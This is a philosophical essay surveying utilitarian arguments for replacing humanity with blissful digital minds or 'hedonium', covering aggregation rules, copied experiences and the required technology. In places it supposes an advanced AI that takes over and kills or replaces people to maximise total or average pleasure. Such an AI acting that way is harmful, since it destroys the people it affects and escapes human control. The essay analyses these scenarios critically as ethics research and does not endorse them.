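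A classical utilitarian might answer that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that nobody has said how to count possible situations. He also doubts that replacing everyone is less feasible than just killing them, as a classical utilitarian might claim. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and pathogens would be extremely difficult to use this way. Advanced AI is one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction, and it might go on to create far more sentient beings than it killed. A classical utilitarian could welcome that outcome if the AI had the right goal, though a mistake could produce suffering on the same scale. Knutsson concludes that neither theory is clearly more likely to recommend killing everyone in practice.

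He also notes that people already accept some killing that prevents something worse, such as putting down a badly injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder, but hardly anyone thinks that creating additional happy beings could justify killing a person. A classical utilitarian can reply that failing to create a vast amount of bliss would be the greater evil, but this assumes missing out on pleasure is bad in the way suffering is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

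Knutsson finds the implications of classical utilitarianism more objectionable than those of negative utilitarianism, but this judgement partly reflects his unusual view that nothing is positively good for anyone. He reports that he has never detected an experience of his that was better than neutral, and that even major accomplishments mainly brought him relief. Someone who thinks they have felt joy has more reason to regret a universe without it, but they would still have to explain why the blissful inhabitants of a paradise should die for one more unit of pleasure. Knutsson seems right that the world destruction argument alone is a poor reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, though this does not make negative utilitarianism more acceptable.

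### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom give the most detailed case that people are an inefficient source of welfare. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much more from each sacrifice than others lose that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make it a practical problem.

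"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than we do. The simplest is that they could need fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, then the energy for one year of human life could support 120 years of digital life. Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than ours. But doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware at first, so speed mostly lets one individual benefit from far more resources and adds little welfare per unit of energy.

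Other advantages come from not having evolved. Hunger limits the pleasure we get from eating, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures. Evolution may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or sex act affects its reproduction as much. A designer who wanted happy minds could drop these limits. Shulman and Bostrom think that advanced technology could make people much happier as well, but that it would cost more, since it might require brain surgery or extensive drug treatment. Radical changes might also destroy the person they were meant to benefit.

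All this assumes that computers can be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle. They warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously. The experts were more doubtful about super-beneficiaries, which are minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Assuming that the first digital mind arrives by 2040, their median estimate was that super-beneficiaries would account for 7.5 per cent of digital welfare ten years later, and the most common answer was zero. Some thought that welfare might not rise in proportion to computing power, or that "1,000 times" a human's welfare has no clear meaning. Others mentioned that utilitarians might create such minds on purpose. These answers are weak evidence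 about conversion, because the question covered only one decade and concerned the capacity of individual minds, so it would not have counted a trillion tiny minds in constant bliss.

Rejecting hedonism may not be enough to avoid the problem. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could also surpass us in knowledge, achievement, friendship and even moral virtue, since they could want only to do what is right from the start of their lives, while all human adults have often done wrong. Knutsson similarly argues that a theory that values beauty as well as well-being could favour replacing our world with a happier and more beautiful one. Adding more values changes what the agent would build, but it protects people only if they have some value that new minds could not have to a greater degree.

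### Replacement without killing

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can design artificial creatures that would have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. The argument does not require hedonism. Nobody would be killed, since each human generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial successors for company. Shiller opposes forcing this on anyone and says only that it would be the good and decent thing to do.

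He starts from the principle, which most people accept, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a comparatively small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice affects who will exist. He argues that we should then also make future generations much better off when this requires only a comparatively small sacrifice from us. Harming people normally differs from failing to benefit them, but when our choice determines who will exist, neither option makes any particular person worse off. A duty not to lower well-being can then only mean a duty not to choose the lower level, which is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the higher one.

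One objection is that we could perfect human beings instead. Shiller replies that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that even perfect humans would need food and space. Another objection is that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile. If so, he says, we could design artificial creatures with the ideal amount of both, which is unlikely to be the amount we have. He takes diversity more seriously. He agrees that something valuable would be lost if all Earth's resources went into identical creatures, however good their lives, so he would reject the Golem Genie's universe. But he would still replace nearly everyone, because he thinks that artificial creatures could be more varied than humans and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

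The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has also written favourably about replacement, in a newspaper article that Knutsson translates. Tännsjö imagines a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö recommends killing people to bring this about.

Replacing humans gradually is harder to object to than massacring them. Suppose a world has enough resources to support 100 happy people. A pleasure maximiser replaces one of them with ten artificial minds, each with 100 times that person's welfare, and repeats this until no humans are left. If every step makes the world better, and if A being better than B and B being better than C means that A is better than C, then the world with no humans is the best in the sequence. Anyone who wants to keep some humans has to say which step makes the world worse, and why.

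Shiller's argument is weakest where it assumes that the harm to us would be small. Many people care deeply about having grandchildren or the survival of their culture. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. But a preference for one's own descendants can matter to a person without implying that anyone else is inferior, and if it does matter, frustrating it is part of the harm.

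A ban on killing would rule out violent conversion. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) thinks the best way to deny that people are replaceable is to accept moral constraints against killing and harming the innocent, and to put the interests of existing individuals before the creation of new ones. This means giving up utilitarianism. McMahan also thinks such constraints can be overridden in extreme conditions, and a choice about a galaxy of blissful minds might be extreme enough. A ban on killing would not affect Shiller's proposal, in which everyone dies naturally.

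### Counting only those who exist anyway

A utilitarian who wants to avoid conversion without accepting constraints can change whose welfare they count or how they add it up. The table scores the three options from the start of this section under four rules. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, which the last row represents by summing the square roots of individuals' welfare.

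| Rule | Keep ten people as they are | Improve their lives | Convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Prior-existence view | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Average of those alive | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Prioritarian sum | 32 | 316 | 44,721 |

Only the prior-existence view favours improving the world over converting it. McMahan argues that it is the only form of utilitarianism on which nobody is replaceable, whether the theory is about pleasure or preferences.

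McMahan also gives a reason to doubt that new beings should count fully. Derek Parfit held that causing someone to exist who will live to 80, instead of a different person who would live to 60, is as important as saving a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. In Parfit's example, the same number of people exist whatever we do, whereas replacing someone adds a person. A closer comparison is between saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 and creating a new person who will live to 60. Each adds 60 years of life, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do either. Most people would probably agree with him, which counts against the total view whether or not conversion is ever possible.

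The usual objection to the prior-existence view is that it gives us no reason, apart from effects on others, to avoid creating someone whose whole life would be misery. McMahan rejects the view partly for this reason. Some philosophers therefore count the suffering of new beings but not their happiness. Shulman and Bostrom mention another version, on which we have no duty to fill the future with happy beings but must make sure that its total welfare is not negative. An agent following this rule might need to create super-beneficiaries to offset any bad lives it could not prevent.

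The protection also ends once super-beneficiaries exist, because they are then among those who exist anyway, and their welfare counts in full. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should then transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. An agent with the prior-existence view therefore has no reason to create the first super-beneficiary, but if someone else creates one, the agent has a reason to give it our resources, even if we die as a result.

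Even without such minds, the agent might not improve the world in the way people expect. An agent that maximised the pleasure of existing people would have no reason to preserve their personalities or projects, except as a means to pleasure. If one person could get much more pleasure from resources than others, perhaps because their mind ran on a computer, then to maximise pleasure the agent should let the others die and give that person the resources.

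A compromise is to discount the pleasure of new beings. In the table, conversion produces 200 times as much pleasure as improvement, so improvement is better only if a new being's pleasure counts for less than 1/200 as much as an existing being's. If hedonium were a million times more efficient than an improved human, the discount would need to be more than a million to one. McMahan gives priority to existing people's interests but recognises that enough new people could still outweigh them, which is one of his reasons for adding constraints.

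### Averages and priority to the worse off

Averaging welfare seems promising because adding people doesn't by itself count as an improvement. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, defends it with the example of a family deciding whether to have another child. If the child is born, its welfare counts equally with everyone else's, but otherwise there is no child whose welfare could count. So if everyone would be better off without the child than anyone would be with it, the family should not have it.

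This is a reasonable way for a family to think, but the average gives no special weight to present members. It would rise if better-off strangers replaced the whole family. In the table, conversion produces a higher average than improvement because the new minds have 2,000 units each and the improved humans only 1,000. An averaging agent could raise the average further by giving all 2,000,000 units to a single mind, if one mind could hold that much. Averaging therefore leads the agent to prefer the conversion with the fewest recipients over the one with the most total pleasure.

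*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that has taken over and maximises average human welfare. Such an AI would prefer a small population, which it could achieve by anything from birth control to killing people. Killing raises the average only if the dead drop out of the calculation. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, cutting short a life that would have gone well lowers it. But counting everyone does not prevent conversion. If the ten people in the example died at once and counted as zeros, and one new mind received everything, the average would still be about 182,000. Averaging over all time also makes present decisions depend on the distant past. Parfit objected that if the ancient Egyptians had wonderful lives, having a happy child today could be wrong because it would lower the average.

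Giving priority to the worse off also does little to weaken the case for conversion. A prioritarian gives less weight to extra pleasure the happier its recipient already is, so a mind with enormous welfare matters less to them than it would to a utilitarian. But each new happy mind still adds to the total, and a thousand of them add a lot. Even a prioritarian who gave no weight to pleasure beyond the best human level would prefer ten minds at that level to one human.

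### Treating humanity as a group

A more recent theory, group prioritarianism, applies this idea to groups instead of individuals. It is meant to show that someone who cares only about welfare can still object to replacing humanity. The value of the world is g(W_h) + g(W_s), where W_h is the total welfare of humans, W_s is the total welfare of super-beneficiaries, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly as a group's welfare increases. Once the super-beneficiaries have a great deal of welfare, an extra unit for them adds less value than an extra unit for humans.

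Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as humans do. If g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. If g is the natural logarithm, each group gets half. Even 0.1 per cent of a galaxy's resources would be far more than humanity has ever had, so people could flourish under the square-root division too.

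But the square-root version protects humans only weakly. If there are 100 units of resources, the best division scores about 316.4, and giving everything to the super-beneficiaries scores about 316.2. On this measure, losing all of humanity makes the world about 0.05 per cent worse, so an agent should get rid of us if doing so would produce a slightly larger gain in some other way. With the logarithm, value falls without limit as human welfare approaches zero, so no amount of bliss elsewhere could compensate for our extinction. The theory gives no clear reason to prefer one function to the other.

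The result also depends on what counts as a group. If everyone is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If all minds form a single group, the theory maximises total welfare, and full conversion is best again. One plausible rule separates groups by differences that explain large gaps in welfare, which would put humans and super-beneficiaries in different groups. But then dividing a group seems to add value even if total welfare stays the same. If a group's value is the square root of its welfare, one group with 1,000 units scores about 32, while two groups with 500 each score about 45 in total. A government could apparently improve the world by oppressing bald people just enough for the welfare gap to make them a separate group.

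To avoid this, the theory can treat worlds that contain different groups as incomparable. The oppression then makes the world neither better nor worse, which is still unsatisfactory. Nor would a series of replacements count as worse if each new set of minds formed its own group. The theory also has odd implications for groups of very different sizes. Suppose a handful of royals live splendidly while an enormous population has lives barely worth living. The large population may have the higher total welfare, in which case adding one more royal with a mediocre life can be better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the large population.

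## Would one experience repeated everywhere be as valuable as the argument assumes?

Single-experience conversion means copying or looping one maximally pleasant experience throughout the available matter. In the case for hedonium, the pleasure in that experience is multiplied by the number of times it occurs. When the Golem Genie fills the universe with a trillion tiny minds in the same state of bliss, a classical utilitarian counts that bliss a trillion times.

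Some people doubt that a trillion copies of an experience amount to more than one experience, some doubt that such a small mind could feel anything, and some think pleasure is worth little unless it belongs to somebody's life. A hedonist can accept several of these objections and build something other than copies of one tiny mind.

### Do exact copies add anything?

Suppose two brains are in exactly the same physical state. Do they produce two experiences or only one? In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom calls the view that there are two "Duplication" and the view that there is only one "Unification". He sets aside the question of how many people there are, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two people might share one.

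If Unification is true, the Genie's trillion minds share a single experience. Looping that experience doesn't create additional ones, because a brain state that occurred earlier counts as a copy just as much as one that occurs far away.

Suppose a computer can run 1,000 experiences. The best possible one is worth 10 units of pleasure, and each of the next best is worth a thousandth of a unit less than the one before. Running the best experience 1,000 times is worth 10,000 units if Duplication is true but only 10 if Unification is true. Running the 1,000 best experiences once each is worth about 9,500 units on either view. Choosing variety therefore loses about 500 units if Duplication is true and gains nearly 9,500 if Unification is true. An agent that maximises expected pleasure and is unsure which view is true should choose variety if it thinks Unification has more than about a 5 per cent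 chance of being true.

The agent could give up far less than this to get variety. Forty independent yes-or-no details, such as whether there is a faint hum in the background, allow more than a trillion different experiences, and most of the details need not affect how good the experience feels. So Unification does very little to protect the existing world. The agent would still convert everything, but into a trillion slight variations on one moment. Anyone who thinks this is no better than a trillion copies must object to something other than counting the same experience twice.

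Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact copy of that person's brain state happened to exist somewhere else, which is very hard to believe.

The universe may well be infinite, in which case chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. On Unification, nobody could then cause or prevent any pain or pleasure, so neither building hedonium nor sparing the people whose atoms it needed would achieve anything. Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject Unification. Duplication allows our actions to cause new experiences, but it leaves hedonists with another problem, because adding pleasure to an infinite total doesn't make it larger.

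He also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will by chance get a faulty reading of 3.1. We can trust our own reading because, if the true temperature is 2.7, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But if Unification is true, each possible experience of seeing a reading occurs exactly once, so accurate readings are no more common than faulty ones.

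The evidence argument has less force if the universe is finite, but the case of the copied pain doesn't depend on the universe's size, and neither does an observation of Bostrom's. He points out that if Unification is true, your brain could start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop again at 10:34.

Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines you and your duplicate lying unconscious side by side while somebody exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any step, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person occupies both places and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who has the experiences. However we describe the exchange, there is a stream of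 experience wherever there is a working brain, so there are two throughout. He seems right, and hedonists can count pleasures without knowing whose they are.

### What counts as another copy

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. A computer that finishes a run in half the time produces the same amount of experience, and its only advantage is that it can start the next run sooner.

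An agent that wanted to produce copies with few resources would also need to know what counts as a separate copy. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Someone slices every component in half lengthwise, slides insulation between the halves, and then moves them apart, leaving two computers. Bostrom argues that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because the halves could not respond differently to different inputs before then.

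Duplication produces a second experience only if the duplicated stretch is large enough, and stays separate for long enough, that it would have been conscious by itself. If every logic gate has a twin, but the signals from each pair merge before reaching the next pair, there is still only one experience, because a single gate is far too simple to support one. Bostrom also argues that if the insulation between the duplicates is unreliable, there can be a fraction of an extra experience.

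This limits some of the ways a pleasure maximiser could save hardware. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that an AI with a hedonistic goal might let many minds share most of their computing machinery. By his own earlier reasoning, minds that shared too much of it would have fewer separate experiences between them than the AI supposed. So even on Duplication, each copy needs a good deal of its own hardware, though there is still room for an enormous number of copies.

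### Is the thousandth copy worth as much as the first?

Someone can accept that there are two experiences and still deny that the second is worth as much as the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai describes a case in which we all live in a computer simulation that is running as 100 identical copies in different places. The organisation running them is nearly out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one going until the end of the universe, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all.

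The expected number of surviving copies is one in either case, so a classical utilitarian should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers the certain option and guesses that most people would too. Dai's explanation is that extra copies add little value as long as one survives. That would also explain why a universe full of copies of one blissful mind seems disappointing.

A commenter on the post suggests that people who prefer the certain option are just averse to risk. Another points out that people usually avoid risks with money because their first hundred dollars is worth more to them than their last. Risk aversion of this kind would apply to copies only if later copies were worth less, so it can't be an alternative to that explanation. A third commenter gives an example without risk, in which there are nine identical copies of Bob and one of Alice, all equally happy, and eight of the ten must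 be deleted. The commenter would delete eight Bobs rather than choose at random, which would probably delete Alice. This seems the better choice, but a classical utilitarian can explain why only by pointing to effects on others.

Discounting copies is harder to accept for pain than for pleasure. If the thousandth copy of a blissful mind adds almost no value, the thousandth copy of a mind in agony presumably adds almost no harm. A torturer who ran the same victim on a thousand computers would then have done little more harm than one who used a single computer. One could discount only pleasures, but that needs a reason, and disappointment at the thought of repeated bliss is a weak one.

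Giving less value to copies of an experience contradicts classical utilitarianism, which adds up each being's pleasure regardless of what exists elsewhere, but it is compatible with the broader hedonistic claim that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. A hedonist could hold that a world's value depends on both the amount and the variety of pleasure in it. An agent maximizing this value would fill the universe with different kinds of bliss, and would still have no reason to keep people as they are.

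### Could so small a mind feel pleasure?

Much of hedonium's supposed efficiency comes from leaving out most of what a mind does. Bostrom says a hedonistic AI might drop faculties such as memory, perception and language, until little remains except reward circuitry. The AI might also simulate this circuitry only roughly, or look up stored answers instead of repeating a calculation. It would take any shortcut that did not reduce pleasure as it defined it. If that definition was wrong, the universe might end up full of machinery that felt nothing.

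Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that a state cut off from any world may lack the meaning that happiness requires. His first example is a deliberately silly program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to its maximum and repeats the statement that it is ultimately happy. The label can't be what makes the program happy, because if English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same statement would mean that the program was ultimately suffering, although nothing inside it would have changed.

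Armstrong holds that symbols in a mind get their meaning by corresponding to things around it. Napoleon's thoughts during a battle track the battle, and he can use them to predict what will happen next. A simulated Napoleon's thoughts can track a simulated battle in the same way. But suppose a brain forms by chance in empty space and goes through the same states as Napoleon's. Its thoughts correspond to nothing around it, and Armstrong thinks we call them thoughts about a battle only because they resemble Napoleon's.

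He then considers a program whose bliss includes building on the memory of an earlier happy experience. Such a program has to store, retrieve and use memories while it runs. Labelling part of it "memory" isn't enough, because programmers could just as easily have labelled that part "spatula". Referring to a memory module stored elsewhere isn't enough either, because someone could replace the module and so change what the program was about without altering the program.

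An expectation can turn out wrong, and a mind can revise it. In an exact loop, the same expectation is always right or always wrong, so Armstrong doubts that it is still an expectation. He also worries that running an identical program everywhere may be no different from running it once and playing a recording everywhere else.

These examples all concern happiness about something, such as a memory or the future, but some pleasure doesn't seem to be about anything. Pearce says that orgasmic bliss lacks an "intentional object", the philosophical term for whatever a mental state is directed at. If the best hedonium is like this, it has no symbols that need a meaning. Armstrong could still ask what makes such a state pleasure rather than pain. A natural answer is that the creature feeling it tries to prolong it, but this requires hedonium to include a creature capable of trying.

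Another reply is that feeling something may require less than understanding it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed that a mental representation becomes conscious when it is available to the whole system, seems to be happening now, and forms part of an experienced world. An animal could probably meet these conditions. If animals can be as happy as people, Armstrong's argument sets a minimum size for a blissful mind, and so limits how densely anyone could pack pleasure into matter. Armstrong thinks the minimum is larger than a human mind, because the mind also needs an environment rich enough to give its thoughts meaning.

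It is hard to see why a mind would have to make plans or discoveries to feel pleasure. If human brains were kept in vats with electrodes stimulating their pleasure centres, they would do neither, but most people would expect them to feel pleasure. Armstrong answers that if we could lobotomise these brains without changing anything, they are in effect lobotomised already. That may be so, but a lobotomised patient can presumably still feel pleasure, for example from a warm bath.

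Suppose the resources that support one person could run a million minimal minds, each with as much pleasure as that person. If Armstrong's requirements made each mind a thousand times larger, the same resources would run a thousand minds, and a pleasure maximiser would still convert the person. Even a full human mind with its own simulated world might need fewer resources as software than in a body that depends on farms and hospitals. Bostrom and Shulman accept that significant consciousness takes significant computation and complexity, but they still count every run.

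Armstrong would probably not object to a universe of complex, varied agents designed to be as happy as possible, though he doubts that "hedonium" is the right word for it. His argument therefore changes what a hedonist should build but gives them no reason to leave the world alone. It does make the attempt riskier, because copying a mind a trillion times would be terrible if the mind were so simple that its states counted equally well as pleasure or pain.

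### A marriage proposal on a loop

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that even if a tiny mind can feel real pleasure and every copy counts, a universe full of those copies would be worth much less than one full of happy lives. Its author thinks that many utilitarians picture the ideal future as a vast number of people with friends and projects, and haven't noticed that the best future under their theory may look nothing like this.

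At present, the only way to produce pleasure is to improve the lives of humans and other animals. With better technology, someone could simulate the mental state of a man about to propose to his girlfriend, add the experience of hearing her say yes, and run this on a loop. This would take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship. Leaving out friends may save computation too. The author compares the online game World of Warcraft, in which 100 players who keep apart each need only a connection to the central computer. If they all gather in one place, there are also 4,950 pairs of players whose actions have to reach each other. A thousand simulated castaways, each alone with trees and rocks, might similarly take less computation than a thousand people who know one another.

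In the author's most extreme case, the most efficient source of pleasure is a single moment in which an excitable butterfly sips nectar from a marigold. Classical utilitarianism then implies that we should fill the universe with copies of that moment, which the author would prefer not to do.

A hedonist might reply that this could never happen, because feeling pleasure requires consciousness, and consciousness requires something like a human life, with beliefs, plans and a sense of time. The author answers with an analogy. Suppose you say that a country's income is what fundamentally matters, but admit that you would stop pursuing it if raising it no longer improved people's welfare. Then you cared fundamentally about welfare all along, even if raising income always does improve it. Likewise, if you would reject the butterfly universe supposing it were possible, you don't believe that pleasure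 is all that matters.

This is a good way for people to find out what they value, but it doesn't refute anyone who would welcome the butterflies, a view the author calls "conceivable, but pretty absurd". It also leaves open whether pleasure requires something like a life. If it does, an agent that cared only about pleasure would create lives without valuing them.

The alternative is to say that pleasure counts only as part of a life. The author agrees that this would remove the worry, but thinks it makes hedonism less plausible, since whatever explains why the life is necessary is likely to be valuable too. The restriction might also exclude some animals, whose pleasures and pains most utilitarians want to count. A utilitarian who adopts the restriction has in effect rejected hedonism.

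### Is variety valuable, or only useful?

Defenders of hedonium often reply that people confuse variety with the good things it usually brings. A man who has only ever seen one-dollar bills judges piles of money by their size. This has always worked, but it would lead him to pick a large pile of ones over a smaller pile of hundreds. Our preference for variety may mislead us in the same way, because in ordinary life a repeated pleasure fades and we learn to want something new.

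If every second feels equally good, five seconds on a beach followed by five seconds at a waterfall contain as much pleasure as ten seconds on the beach. The first seems better, but any thrill from the change of scene is already part of the total, so preferring it for that thrill counts the thrill twice. Similarly, someone who spends a lifetime staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss isn't bored, even though we imagine boredom when we picture it. The man on the proposal loop isn't bored either, because each time he hears the answer as if it were new.

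This shows that many people probably underrate single-experience conversion, but it doesn't show that variety has no value of its own. Some defenders also argue that variety can't have such value, because everything that matters about a situation must show up in the experiences it contains. On their view, once we know how good each experience is, we only have to add them up. But whether the experiences in a universe are all alike is a fact about those experiences, so caring about variety doesn't require appealing to anything beyond them.

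The argument also risks being true only by definition. If the valence of a moment means how much you would prefer to live it again, a life of maximum valence is bound to look like the one you would choose. But many people would rather relive a varied month than one perfect minute 40,000 times, even if they were assured they would never be bored. On this definition, valence can't be a score that each moment has independently of the others.

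The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different defence of optimised pleasure. He thinks critics picture something like a laboratory rat on a drip, when it would actually feel like "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, so he isn't defending his own theory. If he is right, the pleasure in each copy could be much better than the word "hedonium" suggests, and our distaste may come from looking at the machinery from outside.

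But Carlsmith also rejects a common argument that pleasure is the only thing of value. Some hedonists say that we know pleasure is good directly, by feeling it, and that we don't know the value of anything else this way. Carlsmith replies that feeling a pleasure tells us what it is like, which is one more fact about the world, and that concluding it is good takes a further step. Vividly imagining the bliss of hedonium might persuade us that it is worth a great deal, but not that friendship or knowledge is worth nothing.

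### A hedonist who gives no credit for repetition

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that hedonists can value variety. By his definition, hedonism requires only that two beings with exactly the same pleasures and pains have equally good lives, so a pleasure need not add to a life in proportion to its strength. He proposes that a purely repeated pleasure, one that feels no different from pleasures the person has already had, adds nothing in itself to how well that person's life goes.

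Bramble's view seems to undervalue the pleasure of drinking the same coffee every morning. He replies that many pleasures that seem repeated differ subtly, for instance because we have new company, and that exact repetitions can still refresh us and keep us going until the next new pleasure. But he doesn't think new circumstances always bring new pleasures. If a man's pleasures are all bodily, new surroundings mostly give him the same ones by new means.

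The example of the computer that can run 1,000 experiences shows what Bramble's rule would change. In the table, every pleasure counts in full under a simple sum, but repetition within a single life counts for nothing under Bramble's rule.

| What the computer runs | Simple sum | Unification | Bramble's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind has the best experience 1,000 times | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 minds have the best experience once each | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
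| One mind has each of the 1,000 best experiences once | 9,500 | 9,500 | Up to 9,500 |
| 1,000 minds each have a different one of them | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Bramble's rule makes the loop nearly worthless but leaves the value of copies unchanged. An agent that followed it and added up the welfare of all beings would create a mind, give it one moment of perfect bliss, delete it and start another. If anything, this is more disturbing than the loop. The difference between the two may also depend only on how we count beings. A mind that forgets everything at the end of each pass could count as one being with 1,000 repeated pleasures or as 1,000 short-lived beings. The total would be 10 on the first count and 10,000 on the second, even though the experiences were the same.

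Bramble also needs a rule for pain. If repeated pains add nothing, an eternity of the same agony is no worse than a single bout of it. If they do add up within a life, Bramble has to explain why repeated pleasures don't.

Bramble's view of which pleasures are greatest may matter more to what a hedonist would build. Bodily pleasures are easy to notice because they come on suddenly and in one part of the body. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, and we enjoy them most when our attention is on something else, so we may not realise how pleasant they are. If Bramble is right, the best experience to copy might need a sophisticated mind. He suggests that the full pleasures of love also require someone who really loves you, because fake friends and actors would keep getting small things wrong. But a pleasure maximiser could need a real couple only once. After they had produced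 the right moment, replaying the same inputs to the same mind should produce the same feeling without the other person.

### Would anybody be there to enjoy it?

Pearce thinks the expected loss of self puts people off utilitronium, but this may be a poor reason to reject it. He wonders whether people would also stop being the same people if their moods were radically higher, and whether the idea of a self that endures through time makes sense.

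If there are no enduring selves, it is harder to insist that pleasure must belong to a life. We could divide the same stretch of experience into one long life or a thousand short ones, and nothing would settle which division was correct. Bramble's rule would then be hard to apply, and so would averages, which depend on how many beings there are. A simple sum of pleasures would be unaffected, so doubts about the self tend to favour single-experience conversion. But someone could equally conclude that the connections between experiences, such as memory and intention, are what matter, whether or not a self lies behind them. Hedonium with no memory would have few of these connections.

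Pearce also thinks uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, because an intelligent creature has to respond differently to good and bad news. The blissful minds therefore couldn't maintain the machines they ran on. A hedonist could leave the maintenance to other minds, or to machines that feel nothing, though this would use some resources.

Hedonists can't answer some other objections with such an adjustment. Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist who loves her family and has signed a notarised statement that nobody is to put her in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. A neighbour who believes that only pleasure matters kidnaps her in her sleep and puts her in one. He replaces her with an unconscious android that her family will never be able to tell apart from her. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain, and she doesn't know what has happened. This seems wrong to Carlsmith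 because she refused, whatever it does for the quality of her life. More varied pleasures or a more sophisticated machine wouldn't answer this objection. If the objection is right, something besides pleasure and pain matters in itself, and hedonism is false.

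## What technology would conversion require?

Nobody could turn even a small asteroid into hedonium today. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) lists four technologies that would together let a single planet fill a vast region of the universe with intelligent life: fast travel between galaxies, spacecraft that copy themselves, artificial intelligence, and Dyson swarms, which are clouds of solar collectors around a star. A pleasure maximiser would also need whatever it builds to feel good. Its full list is roughly:

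- a physical medium that can have experiences
- a way to design minimal minds and run them on that medium
- equipment to capture most of a star's energy
- factories that can process a planet's worth of material
- self-replicating probes to repeat all this elsewhere

A suitable medium for the minds may already exist, but nobody knows how to check. Simulated brains are an early step towards the minds, and solar panels are an early step towards the energy supply. Nothing close to the required factories or probes exists.

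### Can a computer feel anything?

Nervous tissue is the only material we know can produce experiences. A cautious converter could grow brains in vats, but they would need food, and crops turn at most a few per cent of sunlight into food. Computers would be much more convenient if they could feel.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, weighed the evidence under a range of leading theories of consciousness and found that it counts against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. They found much stronger evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), more capable systems will meet more of the usual indicators of consciousness, but optimists and sceptics already interpret the same evidence differently. Optimists accept that language models stay coherent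 over time and that their reports about themselves match their later behaviour, while sceptics accept only that the models pass conversational tests, which their training in effect prepared them for.

Looking inside language models has not settled whether they are conscious either. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) describes a search for signals that share some properties with the brain activity that accompanies human consciousness. The evidence for such signals was weak in Llama 2, an older model, and much stronger in the larger Llama 3.1. But a signal could have these properties in a machine that feels nothing. In a 2020 survey that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites, about 82 per cent of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3 per cent leaned towards it.

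All this evidence concerns whether machines have any experiences. A converter would also have to know that the experiences were pleasant, and there is even less evidence about whether they would be.

### Building a mind

One way to make a digital mind is to copy a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to reproduce a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style closely, but asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

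The table gives the state of the field as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

| Animal | Share of neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 50% | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, checking under way |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain |
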